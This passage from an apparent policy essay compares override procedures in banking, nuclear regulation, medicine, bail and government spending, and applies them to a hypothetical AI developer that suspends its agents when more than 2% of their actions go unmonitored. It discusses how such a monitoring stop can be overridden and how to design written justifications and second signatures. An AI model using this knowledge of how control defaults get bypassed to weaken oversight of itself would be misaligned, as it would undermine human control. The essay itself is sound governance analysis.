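In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and in 2024 it asked Congress to consider requiring triggers that don't depend on capital. It also wanted the Federal Reserve to add measurable criteria to its procedures for escalating a concern. The Federal Reserve agreed, but a later GAO report found that it had not done so by November 2024. The FDIC planned to tell examiners to "require, instead of consider, escalation" in certain situations, as quoted in Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23 may rest* (2024). This would change a rule that requires a meeting into one that makes escalation the default.

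A review of a third 2023 bank failure, that of First Republic Bank, recommended better guidance on what supervisors should do when a bank breaches the limits in its own risk-appetite statement and fails to act in time, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC “Missed Opportunities” in First Republic Bank Supervision*.

GAO found support for an earlier trigger among the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 of whom wanted to modify the law, but it warned that an additional trigger might be difficult to implement. Early signals are also noisier. A bank with many property loans may be reckless, or it may just operate in a growing town. An early trigger will therefore go off more often when nothing is wrong, and if its consequence is severe, regulators will rightly override it repeatedly. Early triggers work better with mild defaults. For example, an AI developer could stop adding agents when the backlog in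 its monitoring system doubles, long before the unmonitored share reaches 2%.

### Repair it or shut down

Nuclear regulation has an earlier trigger. Each American reactor's licence contains technical specifications, which list the equipment the reactor needs and the limits it must stay within. These include limiting conditions for operation, which set the lowest equipment performance at which the plant is safe to run. When a reactor doesn't meet one of these conditions, its operator must shut it down or follow a remedy the specifications permit, according to the rule in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

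The usual remedy is a fixed time for repairs. Safety systems have duplicates so that a single failure can't disable them, and the specifications normally require every duplicate to work. An older notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that if one breaks, the operator has a set time to fix it before moving the plant to a safe condition. In a system with two pumps, for example, the clock starts when the first pump fails, while the other is still running. A bank regulator who waits for capital to fall is more like an operator who waits for the second pump to fail before acting.

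Under one plant's specifications, NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, an operator facing a situation that the specifications don't cover has eight hours to bring the reactor to hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown, unless the staff can restore a permitted condition first. In hot shutdown, the nuclear reaction has stopped but the system is still at high temperature. The plant's staff carry out the shutdown without needing anyone's permission.

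Safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material, are stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a reactor that exceeds one must shut down, with no time for repairs and no alternative. The regulator's procedure for suspending the default can't permit operation beyond a safety limit either. The rules therefore allow overrides only for less serious breaches.

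Plants are allowed some time for repairs before they must shut down because shutting down is itself somewhat dangerous. The NRC regards steady operation and full shutdown as the two safest states for a reactor, and the change from one to the other can add risk. NRC's *Issue 59* compared the options for a plant with degraded emergency cooling. One danger is a loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away in normal operation, because the emergency systems are then needed. In the data it used, this happened 0.58 times per reactor per year, so the chance of it happening during three more days of operation while staff repair the cooling is about 0.5%. The analysis depended on the probability that shutting down itself causes a loss of feedwater. If that probability is above about 1 in 200, shutting down is the worse choice, at least for this hazard.

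### Asking the regulator to suspend the default

An operator in this position can ask for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a specification for a short time. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) replaced the earlier procedure, Inspection Manual Chapter 0410, last issued in 2013. NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) records an update to related guidance this July.

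The plant's operator makes the request, normally in a recorded conference call, and follows up in writing within two working days whether the answer was yes or no. The head of the NRC's regional office, or a senior deputy, decides with the agreement of managers at headquarters. The operator has to show that it understands the cause, couldn't reasonably have avoided the situation, and doesn't have time to change the licence in the ordinary way. It must also describe how it will make up for the missing equipment. It can't use the procedure for planned maintenance, for convenience, or to get round an earlier refusal on the same technical grounds.

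The specification still applies while the NRC considers the request. If the repair time runs out before the staff decide, the operator must start shutting down. Nobody gains by delaying the decision, which is a large part of why the default is binding in practice.

The test is whether the extra time leaves the public at no greater net risk once the operator's precautions are in place. The NRC multiplies the increase in the yearly rate of core damage by the length of the notice, and its guideline is a maximum of 5 in 10 million. Suppose a broken pump raises the rate by 3 in 100,000 a year. Over five days the added probability is 3/100,000 × 5/365, or about 4 in 10 million, which is within the guideline. Over seven days it is nearly 6 in 10 million, which exceeds it. A longer exception is therefore harder to justify. The guideline isn't a strict pass mark, since the staff also weigh factors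 that can't be quantified.

Notices lasting more than five days should be rare, and anyone who requests one has to explain why an emergency change to the licence wouldn't work. Another passage in the same procedure gives the threshold as 72 hours. The regional office can end a notice early for any reason, and must do so if later information doesn't support the notice. Within two working days of the written request, the office sends a letter giving its reasons and naming the main staff involved. The NRC posts the letter on its public website, even when it refuses the request.

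A violation covered by a notice is still a violation, and the NRC will normally take enforcement action over any earlier violations that caused the problem, according to NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*. An operator that neglected a pump for months may get both its five days and a penalty.

The procedure resembles the arrangement that Halac and Yared found best when checks are cheap, in which asking is easy but someone verifies the claim. NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Operating Power Reactors* estimates that each request takes the operator 150 hours, or about $40,000 at the agency's hourly rate, and calls this burden inconsequential compared with closing the plant. The checks might deter operators, since the form is too small a burden to do so. The NRC's risk analysts make their own estimate, and its inspectors stationed at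 the plant look at equipment and records rather than rely on what the company says over the phone.

NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 20 notices in 2003 and 15 in the five years from 2021 to 2025. Operators don't seem to have come to treat the notices as routine, although the decline could also be due to better equipment or longer repair times in the specifications. The list has 52 entries from 2011 to 2025, including one extension and two marked as denied. Seven of the 52 are for Wolf Creek, a plant in Kansas. It received notices in January and June 2013, and the NRC turned down a third request that October.

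Two refusals in fifteen years are weak evidence that the regulator approves requests automatically, because the published letters miss some refusals, probably most of them. Operators normally talk to the regulator informally before they ask, and one who hears that a request is hopeless can drop it without further documentation. The letters also leave out any case in which the plant shut down without asking. Calculating an override rate would require the number of times operators ran out of repair time, which the list doesn't give.

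The outsiders in the two designs have different interests. A bank can't grant itself more time, but the regulator that asks the FDIC for an alternative has supervised the bank for years, and a closure may reflect badly on that regulator. (The largest banks have a separate systemic risk exception.) The NRC doesn't own the plant or lose money while it is shut. It needs enough expertise to judge a request within hours, and its procedure calls for about ten people to take part in the decision, from the inspector at the site to risk analysts at headquarters. If some of them can't be found, the regional head may go ahead without them after consulting headquarters or, if that isn't possible, a regional colleague.

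Operators have one override of their own. In an emergency, they may depart from the specifications without prior approval if they must act immediately to protect public health and safety, but not to meet a deadline for delivering electricity.

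## The written justification

A nuclear operator that wants an exception has to give its reasons, and the regulator's own analysts then check them. Many rules require reasons but no check. Even if nobody checks, having to write a reason could change a decision, because people think harder, don't want their name on a weak case, or find typing a nuisance. The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors often override rules and researchers can set up a clinic's software to ask only some of them for a reason.

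### A reason for every antibiotic

Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, such as colds and bronchitis, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Doctors know this but often prescribe them anyway. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) reports an 18-month trial of three remedies with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the remedies.

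The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes one remedy, a prompt for a written reason. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that didn't call for one, an alert summarised the guideline. A clinician who still wanted to prescribe had to tick a box and type a reason, with no list to choose from. The alert warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would include the words "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order didn't have to give a reason.

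In practices with the prompt, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. In the control practices it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, a drop well over half as large, perhaps because every clinician in the trial took a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were monitoring their prescribing. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a 2020 review, reports that the adjusted effect of the prompt was a reduction of 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). That is about one unnecessary prescription avoided in every 14 visits, a good result for such a simple intervention.

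An earlier pilot of the same prompt found no effect. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, gave it to 14 of 28 clinicians at a Chicago clinic. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% with the prompt and from 29.4% to 5.9% without it. After adjustment, the odds of an unnecessary prescription were almost the same in both groups (odds ratio 0.98). The pilot was too small to settle much. Its confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have halved the odds or doubled them. Prescribing fell sharply even among the four clinicians who received none of the interventions. Persell and colleagues suspected that clinicians prescribed more carefully because they knew they were in a study, or that colleagues in the same clinic influenced each other.

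The larger trial's effect also depended on the prompt staying in place. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reported that prescribing rose relative to the control practices in the year after the researchers switched the remedies off. In their follow-up study, Linder and colleagues (2017) found that the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had used the prompt and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices. By then, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Another remedy, a monthly email that compared clinicians with the "top performers" who prescribed least, had a more lasting effect. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers thought the clinicians who received it may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image.

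The prompt seems to have worked mostly by adding a little effort, like the *c* in the invented model of overrides, and its effect ended when doctors no longer had to type a reason. If typing reasons had taught them to think differently, the habit should have continued after the text box was removed.

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024), a newer trial, tested the same idea on other kinds of overtreatment. Persell and a partly overlapping team randomised 60 practices. Their alerts combined warnings about harm, reminders of professional norms and pressure to account for the decision, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the written reason. Over 18 months, unnecessary prostate cancer tests in older men fell by 8.7 per 100 patients a year relative to practices that received only education, while overtreatment of diabetes fell by 1.4.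 Diabetes overtreatment may have been harder to reduce because cutting back on the drugs means undoing a treatment the patient is used to, whereas ordering a test is a fresh decision each time. A leader who wants to keep agents running is in a somewhat similar position to a doctor continuing those drugs.

### Alerts that doctors click through

Hospital prescribing software also warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations, and usually lets them override the warning. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that doctors overrode 52.6% of nearly 160,000 such alerts. When the researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records, they judged only 53% appropriate, so roughly a quarter of all alerts were overridden inappropriately.

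The share of overrides that were appropriate differed greatly between kinds of alert. Doctors overrode about 77% of the allergy alerts, and 92% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode about 78% of the alerts about patients with weak kidneys, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. Doctors dismissed the kidney alerts, which were mostly right, about as often as the allergy alerts, which were mostly false alarms.

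Frequent alerts seem to wear people down. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) reports that among 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit. Repeating the same reminder for the same patient lowered acceptance further. But clinicians didn't become steadily less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, so the problem was apparently the number of useless alerts rather than mere familiarity.

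Forcing doctors to respond doesn't fix this by itself. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied doctors who prescribed warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with common anti-inflammatory painkillers, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. Some doctors saw the ordinary commercial alert, which they could ignore, and others saw a custom alert that required an answer. The doctors dropped the risky order after 25% of the custom alerts and 28% of the ordinary ones, so requiring an answer had no measurable benefit.

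The antibiotic prompt may have done better because it asked for a reason in the clinician's own words, colleagues could read that reason later, and the prompt appeared rarely. In the Chicago pilot, only about 7% of visits were for relevant infections, so few clinicians can have grown tired of it. The antibiotic prompt and the failed alert involved different drugs and hospitals, so nobody can say which feature mattered most. Still, a form with a drop-down menu that appears five times a day is more like the failed alert.

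### A block that was hard to override

The same Philadelphia group also tried making an override very difficult. Taking warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, makes bleeding much more likely. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial, begun in August 2006, of nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians who had ordered both drugs and warned them, as they had done before the trial. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need".

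Clinicians could get around the block either by phoning the pharmacy to argue the case or by entering one specific reason in the alert window, that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only 7 of 194 alerts. A ready-made reason doesn't have to become a loophole, at least when it is narrow and a false claim would be evident from the patient's chart.

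The block worked far better than the phone calls. Clinicians gave up the risky order after 57% of alerts, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent orders in the control group. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but a clear gap remained at the end.

The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early anyway, though it had originally wondered whether it was ethical to deny the control group such an obviously good alert. Two patients had waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. A third had waited three days for the antibiotic, and a fourth, who was critically ill, should have received it preventively but didn't. None of the four came to identifiable harm.

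The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the four problems mean that about one patient in 13 had treatment delayed or missed. The block also probably prevented around 85 risky orders (the difference between 57% and 13.5%, applied to 194 alerts). Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the treatment problems or the prevented orders matter more, because the trial didn't establish how many patients the combination would have harmed. A delayed drug shows up in the chart within days, but there is no record of the bleeds the block prevented.

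In the invented model, when overriding is too burdensome, some people who ought to get an exception don't ask, or ask too late. An AI developer can't assume that stopping by default protects it from this problem. If the suspended agents were patching a security hole, the delay would be dangerous too, and the company would need a quick way to lift the suspension for that one job.

### Kentucky's bail judges

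In much of the United States, a judge can require an arrested person to put up money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has also formally scored each defendant's risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. A court officer adds up points for things like missed court dates, then phones a judge and reports whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The judge decides in a few minutes.

Under House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011, defendants with low or moderate scores should by default go free without paying, unless the judge gave a reason for deciding otherwise. The default covered 90% of cases. The judge only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", which hardly counted as a justification.

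Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 to measure the default's effect. Judges had the same risk levels before and after the law, so new information about defendants couldn't explain a change. Albright compared defendants with scores below 14, whom the default covered, with higher-scoring defendants, whom it didn't, before and after June 2011. The default raised the share released without a money condition by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about half. Albright also compared only defendants close to the cut-off, subtracting the gap between the two sides before the law, and again found a relative increase of about half.

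Judges still often overrode the default. Before the law, 32% of all defendants avoided money bail, which is at most 36% of the group that the default later covered. The raw rate in that group then rose by 15 to 20 points, so even on the highest estimates, judges departed from the default in more than four cases out of ten. The legislature had set the default far from existing practice. Albright calculates that the cut-off would have had to be 4 points instead of 14 to match what judges were already doing.

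The default affected judges' decisions even though it was easy to override, which Albright attributes to a change in who takes the blame. If a judge frees someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. A judge who goes against a recommendation and gets it wrong can't say that. The default can therefore work by reducing the blame judges risk when they follow it, without making it harder to override. An AI company could benefit in the same way. A safety officer who lets a suspension stand doesn't have to win an argument with the head of engineering, because the rule has already stopped the agents.

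The change in Kentucky didn't last. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by law professor Megan Stevenson, covers several years of bail decisions in more than a million criminal cases. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that gain was gone by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). Most of that decline falls outside Albright's data. Stevenson relied on breaks in the trend and had no comparison group like Albright's, so other changes in the courts could account for some of it. Actual releases also rose much less than decisions to waive money bail, and missed court dates and crime before trial increased somewhat.

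Elections may partly explain the decline. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that the politics of choosing and keeping judges discourages them from following the tool. A legal default gives judges some political cover, but probably less each year after the legislature passed it, and an opponent's campaign advert won't mention that House Bill 463 set the default.

When judges used their discretion, Black defendants gained less from the default than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded to it less, rather than because individual judges treated the two groups differently. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed areas may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection. Stevenson likewise found large differences between regions, and no effect on racial gaps in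 detention once she allowed for separate regional trends. In other jurisdictions with risk tools, some judges follow the recommendation to release low-risk defendants and others don't, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). A judge saying "flight risk" aloud would not have revealed any of these patterns. Albright and Stevenson had to find them in court records years later.

Overrides of this kind also tend to be poor. In another American bail system, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than chance. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

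Kentucky's default favored release, so a judge who overrode it was usually being cautious. At an AI developer, the default is to stop, and overriding it is the risky choice. Even so, both judges and executives tend to avoid the mistake that people will notice. A judge fears a crime that makes the evening news more than the weeks a harmless person spends in jail. A chief executive can see a missed launch date more easily than damage that an unwatched action may or may not have caused.

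### When people think and when they defend

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on accountability, the expectation that you may have to justify your beliefs, feelings or actions to others. Accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know their audience's views. The audience should also care about accuracy, judge how people reached the decision rather than how it turned out, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

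Without those conditions, accountability can make matters worse. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their position toward it. People who have to explain a choice after committing to it mostly look for arguments in its favour, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. Responsibility for results can also lead people to put more resources into a failing project in the hope of rescuing it. Even people who think carefully may choose the option that is easiest to defend when another would be better.

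The head of engineering who fills in the developer's override form that Tuesday has promised a release on Friday, has already decided that the alarm is probably false, and is writing to a chief executive who plainly wants to hear that. Nearly every condition is missing. The justification will be well written and will give several arguments, all in favor of the override.

The antibiotic prompt doesn't fit the theory perfectly either, since it reduced prescribing even though it appeared after the clinician had chosen a drug. One explanation is that an order on a screen isn't much of a commitment when a click can cancel it. The prompt could work by making a half-formed choice slightly embarrassing, even if it didn't improve anyone's reasoning. That would also fit with the effect disappearing after the trial.

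A promise made before the decision may do more. *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker, Knight and colleagues, 2014) tested a large letter in which clinicians promised their patients to avoid antibiotics that would do more harm than good. Each clinician signed the letter, and it hung in the examination room with their photograph for 12 weeks. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 43.5% to 33.7% among clinicians with the letter and rose from 42.8% to 52.7% among those without it, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. The size of the effect is doubtful, because there were only 14 clinicians and half of the difference comes from the rise in the control group. But the timing was right, because the clinicians committed themselves before seeing the patient, and anyone who then wanted to prescribe inappropriately had to contradict their own letter.

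### From prescriptions to product releases

All of this evidence concerns people who make many small decisions, usually alone and within minutes. A frontier AI developer might override a default a few times a year, after hours of argument, with a lot of money at stake. Some of the findings should apply to developers better than others.

The effort of writing a justification won't deter people at an AI company from overriding an escalation. A doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic gains a shorter conversation and a happier patient, so having to write a sentence of explanation is a noticeable burden. Writing a page is a negligible burden compared with what a company gains from a major release, especially when a language model can produce a fluent draft in seconds.

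The embarrassment doctors feel about giving a weak reason in writing might also affect executives. Doctors' notes go to busy colleagues, whereas a board or a court might study an executive's memo line by line. That scrutiny could make executives more careful about their decisions, or only about their wording. A company's lawyers would probably push for careful wording, with reasons too general to be proved wrong.

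The effect of blame should carry over best to AI companies, because it doesn't depend on how often a decision comes up, and the people there who would like to stop probably need protection from blame at least as much as a Kentucky judge does. The gradual return to old habits is likely to carry over too, especially after several suspensions turn out to be false alarms.

Alert fatigue should be less of a problem when breaches are rare, but it could still develop at a company where a faulty log repeatedly triggers the same alarm.

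A company also can't tell from its own override rate whether its form works. If it has ten breaches a year and the form lowers the override rate by 7 percentage points, as the antibiotic prompt did, the form prevents one override about every 17 months. Persell and colleagues couldn't detect an effect of that size with 889 visits in their pilot year. The company would have to judge its form by reading what people write in it.

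### What the form should ask for

Whoever proposes the override should write down the case before the decision meeting and before the chief executive has expressed a view, and the company's system should record the time. Someone who starts the form after the agents are running again is defending a decision already made. The poster trial suggests starting even earlier, on the day the company sets the limit. Leaders could then sign a short list of the reasons they would accept for exceeding 2%, such as a proven logging fault or an urgent security repair, while they have no release to protect. The Philadelphia block had one narrow exception of this sort, and clinicians didn't abuse it.

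On the form, the writer should state what they know that the rule didn't take into account, such as late log records or the danger of interrupting a particular job. A shipping date doesn't qualify, because it was foreseeable when the rule was written. Better bail judges seem to base their overrides on this kind of information. The writer should use their own words, since a menu makes it too easy to pick whichever reason was accepted last time.

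The written justification should also state what evidence would change the writer's mind, with a number where possible. In the hypothetical Tuesday case, the count of unmonitored actions was 3,000 over the limit, so at least 3,000 missing records have to turn up. If the head of engineering writes that figure down before anyone looks for the records, it is much harder to decide afterwards that 2,400 is close enough.

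Finally, the form needs a named reader, rather than a group such as "the risk committee", who will question the writer on a set date. Going by Lerner and Tetlock, the reader should understand the monitoring system, have no stake in the release, and keep their opinion to themselves until the form is in. They should ask how the writer reached the conclusion even when nothing went wrong, because people who get lucky with one override learn to take another. This job is separate from approving the override, although one person could do both.

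An override must be refused if its justification is left blank. The antibiotic prompt let clinicians leave the box empty and prescribe anyway, though this left an awkward line in the record. *Clinicians’ Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2025 study, argues that for anyone trying to curb overuse, an antibiotic without a documented reason is functionally the same as an inappropriate one. An AI developer could easily apply the same principle in software by keeping the agents' credentials switched off until the form is complete.

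The written justification needs no more than a page. Tuesday's might include the explanation that 3,500 records arrived late because a storage server was down, and a commitment from the head of engineering to withdraw the request if fewer than 3,000 of those records match the monitor's own files. It would also name an engineer from another team who will check by noon on Wednesday. If the engineer finds only 2,400 matching records, the true share is 2.3% and the agents stay off.

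## The second signature

Even good written reasons for an override come from someone who wants it. A second signature adds a person who can refuse. In the running example, the head of engineering asks for the agents back, and the safety officer has to agree. This helps only if the officer would sometimes refuse such a request.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose that two people each approve 30% of bad overrides, meaning those that do more harm than good. If they judge independently, both approve 30% of 30%, so 9% get through. But if the second person copies the first in 80% of cases and judges independently in the rest, the share that gets through is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 9%, or about 26%. That is only slightly less than the 30% that would get through with one signature. It would take eight such copiers, one after another, to bring the share down to 9%.

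Two people can also both approve a bad override without one copying the other. Suppose a fifth of bad overrides come with a file so convincing that anyone would sign, perhaps because the engineers chose which logs to include. Each person approves all of those and 12.5% of the others, which is still 30% overall. But two honest people who never speak to each other now both approve about 21% of bad overrides, because the same file misleads them both.

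Two independent reviewers also block more good overrides. If each person wrongly refuses 10% of good overrides, two independent reviewers block 19% of them, while a pair in which the second reviewer usually copies the first blocks about 12%. Teams complain when someone refuses a good request, so a company may come to prefer the reviewer who copies without deciding to.

### Two officials and a bribe

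Requiring two people to agree is often called the four-eyes principle, and anti-corruption bodies widely recommend it. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich and found that it increased corruption.

In each round of the game, a client could send up to 12 units of money to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units to do the client a favour worth 16. The favour cost the public 24 units, which came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The official could also keep the money and do nothing. The same people played together for ten rounds.

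In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two had to agree. The two voted separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's vote and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't produce agreement, the client got no favour, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Officials who decided alone completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs of officials did so 47% of the time when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the two had acted independently, each at the 25% rate, the figure should have been roughly 6%.

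Both officials initially wanted to do the favour in only 24% of cases with full bribes and 22% with split ones, so if the first vote had been final, the pairs would have been about as corrupt as a single official. The increase came from pairs who disagreed at first. The reluctant official gave way in 73% of those cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones, despite holding a veto.

Schickora also sorted the 132 statements in the messages. More than half argued for whatever would earn the most over the remaining rounds, and about 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone mentioned the harm, an argument for profit usually followed, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. Only about 16 statements mentioned the harm, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Pairs also trained the client better than single officials did, because they turned down small bribes more often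 and rewarded large ones.

These participants were anonymous and played for a few euros, and both officials gained from the bribe. The experiment therefore applies much better to two executives whose bonuses depend on Friday's release than to an approver with no stake in it.

The result may also depend on whether the pair is offering the bribe or receiving it. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, had two people decide together whether to offer a bribe. This made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the same people played repeatedly. So requiring a second signer doesn't always backfire, though neither experiment gives much reason to trust one who shares the first signer's interests.

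Schickora's first votes suggest an easy precaution. The safety officer should record a verdict before talking to the head of engineering, and the company should keep that verdict on file even if the officer later changes their mind.

### Two nurses and a dose

Hospitals offer a test of whether a second person helps when the motives are good. Two nurses who double-check a child's medicine have no bribe to share, and both want the child to get the right dose.

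Double-checking is common, but the evidence for it is surprisingly thin. A systematic review led by Koyama found 13 studies with usable numbers. Only three were of good quality, and none measured harm to patients. In the best experiment, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient after researchers had planted two errors. Pairs told to double-check caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for pairs using a single check. They caught the wrong drug every time, compared with 54% for the single-check pairs. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may simply be warier of insulin.

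An older trial on three wards of a geriatric unit covered 129,234 doses. It found 2.12 errors per thousand with double-checking and 2.98 without, but relied partly on staff to report their own mistakes.

A larger observational study shows that nurses can routinely double-check doses without doing so independently. Researchers shadowed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these, and explained in detail that neither nurse should tell the other what to expect. The nurses completed a double check for 93.5% of those doses, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other something about what to expect before the check.

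Error rates were practically the same with a required check as without one, at 72 and 71 per 100 doses. The study had too few independent checks to show whether they would have worked. The required checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

For the other 1,577 doses, checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it about a quarter of the time. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, a difference that remained after adjustment for the nurses' experience and other factors. These checks were hardly ever independent either. They seem to have helped because the nurse asked when she was unsure, and so presumably wanted an answer, whereas an executive who needs a signature by Friday is asking in order to meet a deadline. Nurses who choose to check may also be more careful in general, which no adjustment fully removes.

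The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defends the practice if hospitals use it judiciously. That seems fair, because the studies mostly didn't test independent double checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a more recent review, points out that a record of a check doesn't mean that anyone checked independently or with full attention. An auditor in Sydney who looked only at whether checks were completed would have found that nurses followed the rule more than 90% of the time.

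An AI developer can avoid part of this problem because it has hours rather than minutes. The safety officer could receive the raw monitoring files without the head of engineering's explanation, work out the unmonitored share independently, and only then read the form.

### Who should sign

How independent a person can be depends mostly on their job. The table sets out the usual position of five possible approvers.

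| Approver | What they know | What a refusal may cost them | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | The system, often better than the boss does | Promotion or the job itself | The person asking, or that person's allies |
| Peer, such as the head of another team | The company's systems in general | Goodwill, and a favourable answer to their own next request | The chief executive |
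| Risk or safety officer | The limits and the history of breaches | Influence over later decisions, perhaps the post | The chief executive, unless the board reserves that power |
| Board of directors | Mostly what management reports | Profits, and good relations with the chief executive | Shareholders |
| Outsider, such as a regulator | What the company shows them and what they can inspect | Little, unless the company pays them | Nobody at the company |

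The more independent second signers are, the less they tend to know about the case. A subordinate may know why the logs are late but can't easily tell the boss that the request is weak. Koyama's review cites the same problem in nursing, where a junior nurse may not correct a senior's mistake.

Peers have a subtler difficulty because people like colleagues who don't check. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task in which they could report their performance honestly or cheat for money, under a leader who could verify the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and invested more money with them in a later game. A second study found this advantage when the cheating benefited both sides rather than when it came at the leader's expense. A head of research who approves the head of engineering's request without checking it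 may gain goodwill, while people who aren't present bear the risk.

An outsider who knows little about the system can still stop more bad overrides than a well-informed second signer who mostly copies the first. Suppose the first signer approves 30% of bad overrides and the outsider approves half of those that reach them. Together they let through 15%, compared with 26% when the second signer is the copier. However, the outsider may also refuse half of the good overrides. A company can reduce this problem by having an engineer from another team check whether the records really arrived late, and having someone whom neither executive can dismiss decide whether that is a good enough reason.

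A regulator comes closer than a board to being the ideal choice for that decision. Some AI companies give their boards a role in overseeing releases, but directors share the company's interest in carrying on, so they are mostly independent only of the chief executive's personal ambitions. The law on failing banks already gives a regulator this role by requiring the FDIC's agreement to delay a closure.

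### The official who makes the minister sign

In British government, the second person is the department's senior official, usually called the permanent secretary. As accounting officer, this official answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. When a minister wants to spend it badly, the official can refuse to take responsibility but can't block the decision.

*Ministerial Directions*, the government's collection of such cases, sets out the steps. The accounting officer examines a significant proposal and raises any problem with the minister. If the minister wants to go ahead with something that doesn't meet the government's spending standards, the official should ask for a formal written order, known as a ministerial direction. The standards require spending to be lawful, proper, good value for money and workable in practice. According to the Institute for Government,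 the official then carries out the order, but the minister bears the responsibility. The department must tell the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, which passes the matter to the Public Accounts Committee of MPs.

Since 2011 the government has been expected to publish directions unless there is a reason for secrecy. According to a Treasury answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced on the site Parallel Parliament, if a direction is kept confidential, the accounting officer must send it to the chairs of two select committees, explain why it is confidential and say when it is likely to be published.

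Directions are rare. Figures in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, add up to 26 between 1990 and mid-2000, with never more than five in a year. The government published none from 2011 to 2014. There were seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021).

A low count could mean that officials and ministers agree, or that officials talk ministers out of bad ideas in private. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) accepts that the threat of a direction can prevent poor decisions. But it also names large projects with obvious problems where no official had asked for a direction, such as the health service's national IT programme. It found that officials lacked the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because civil servants see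 doing so as bad for their careers. Ministers had also been seeking more say over who gets the top jobs. Prospect likewise reports that asking for a direction may limit an official's career, while ministers rarely suffer even when the direction turns out to be a mistake.

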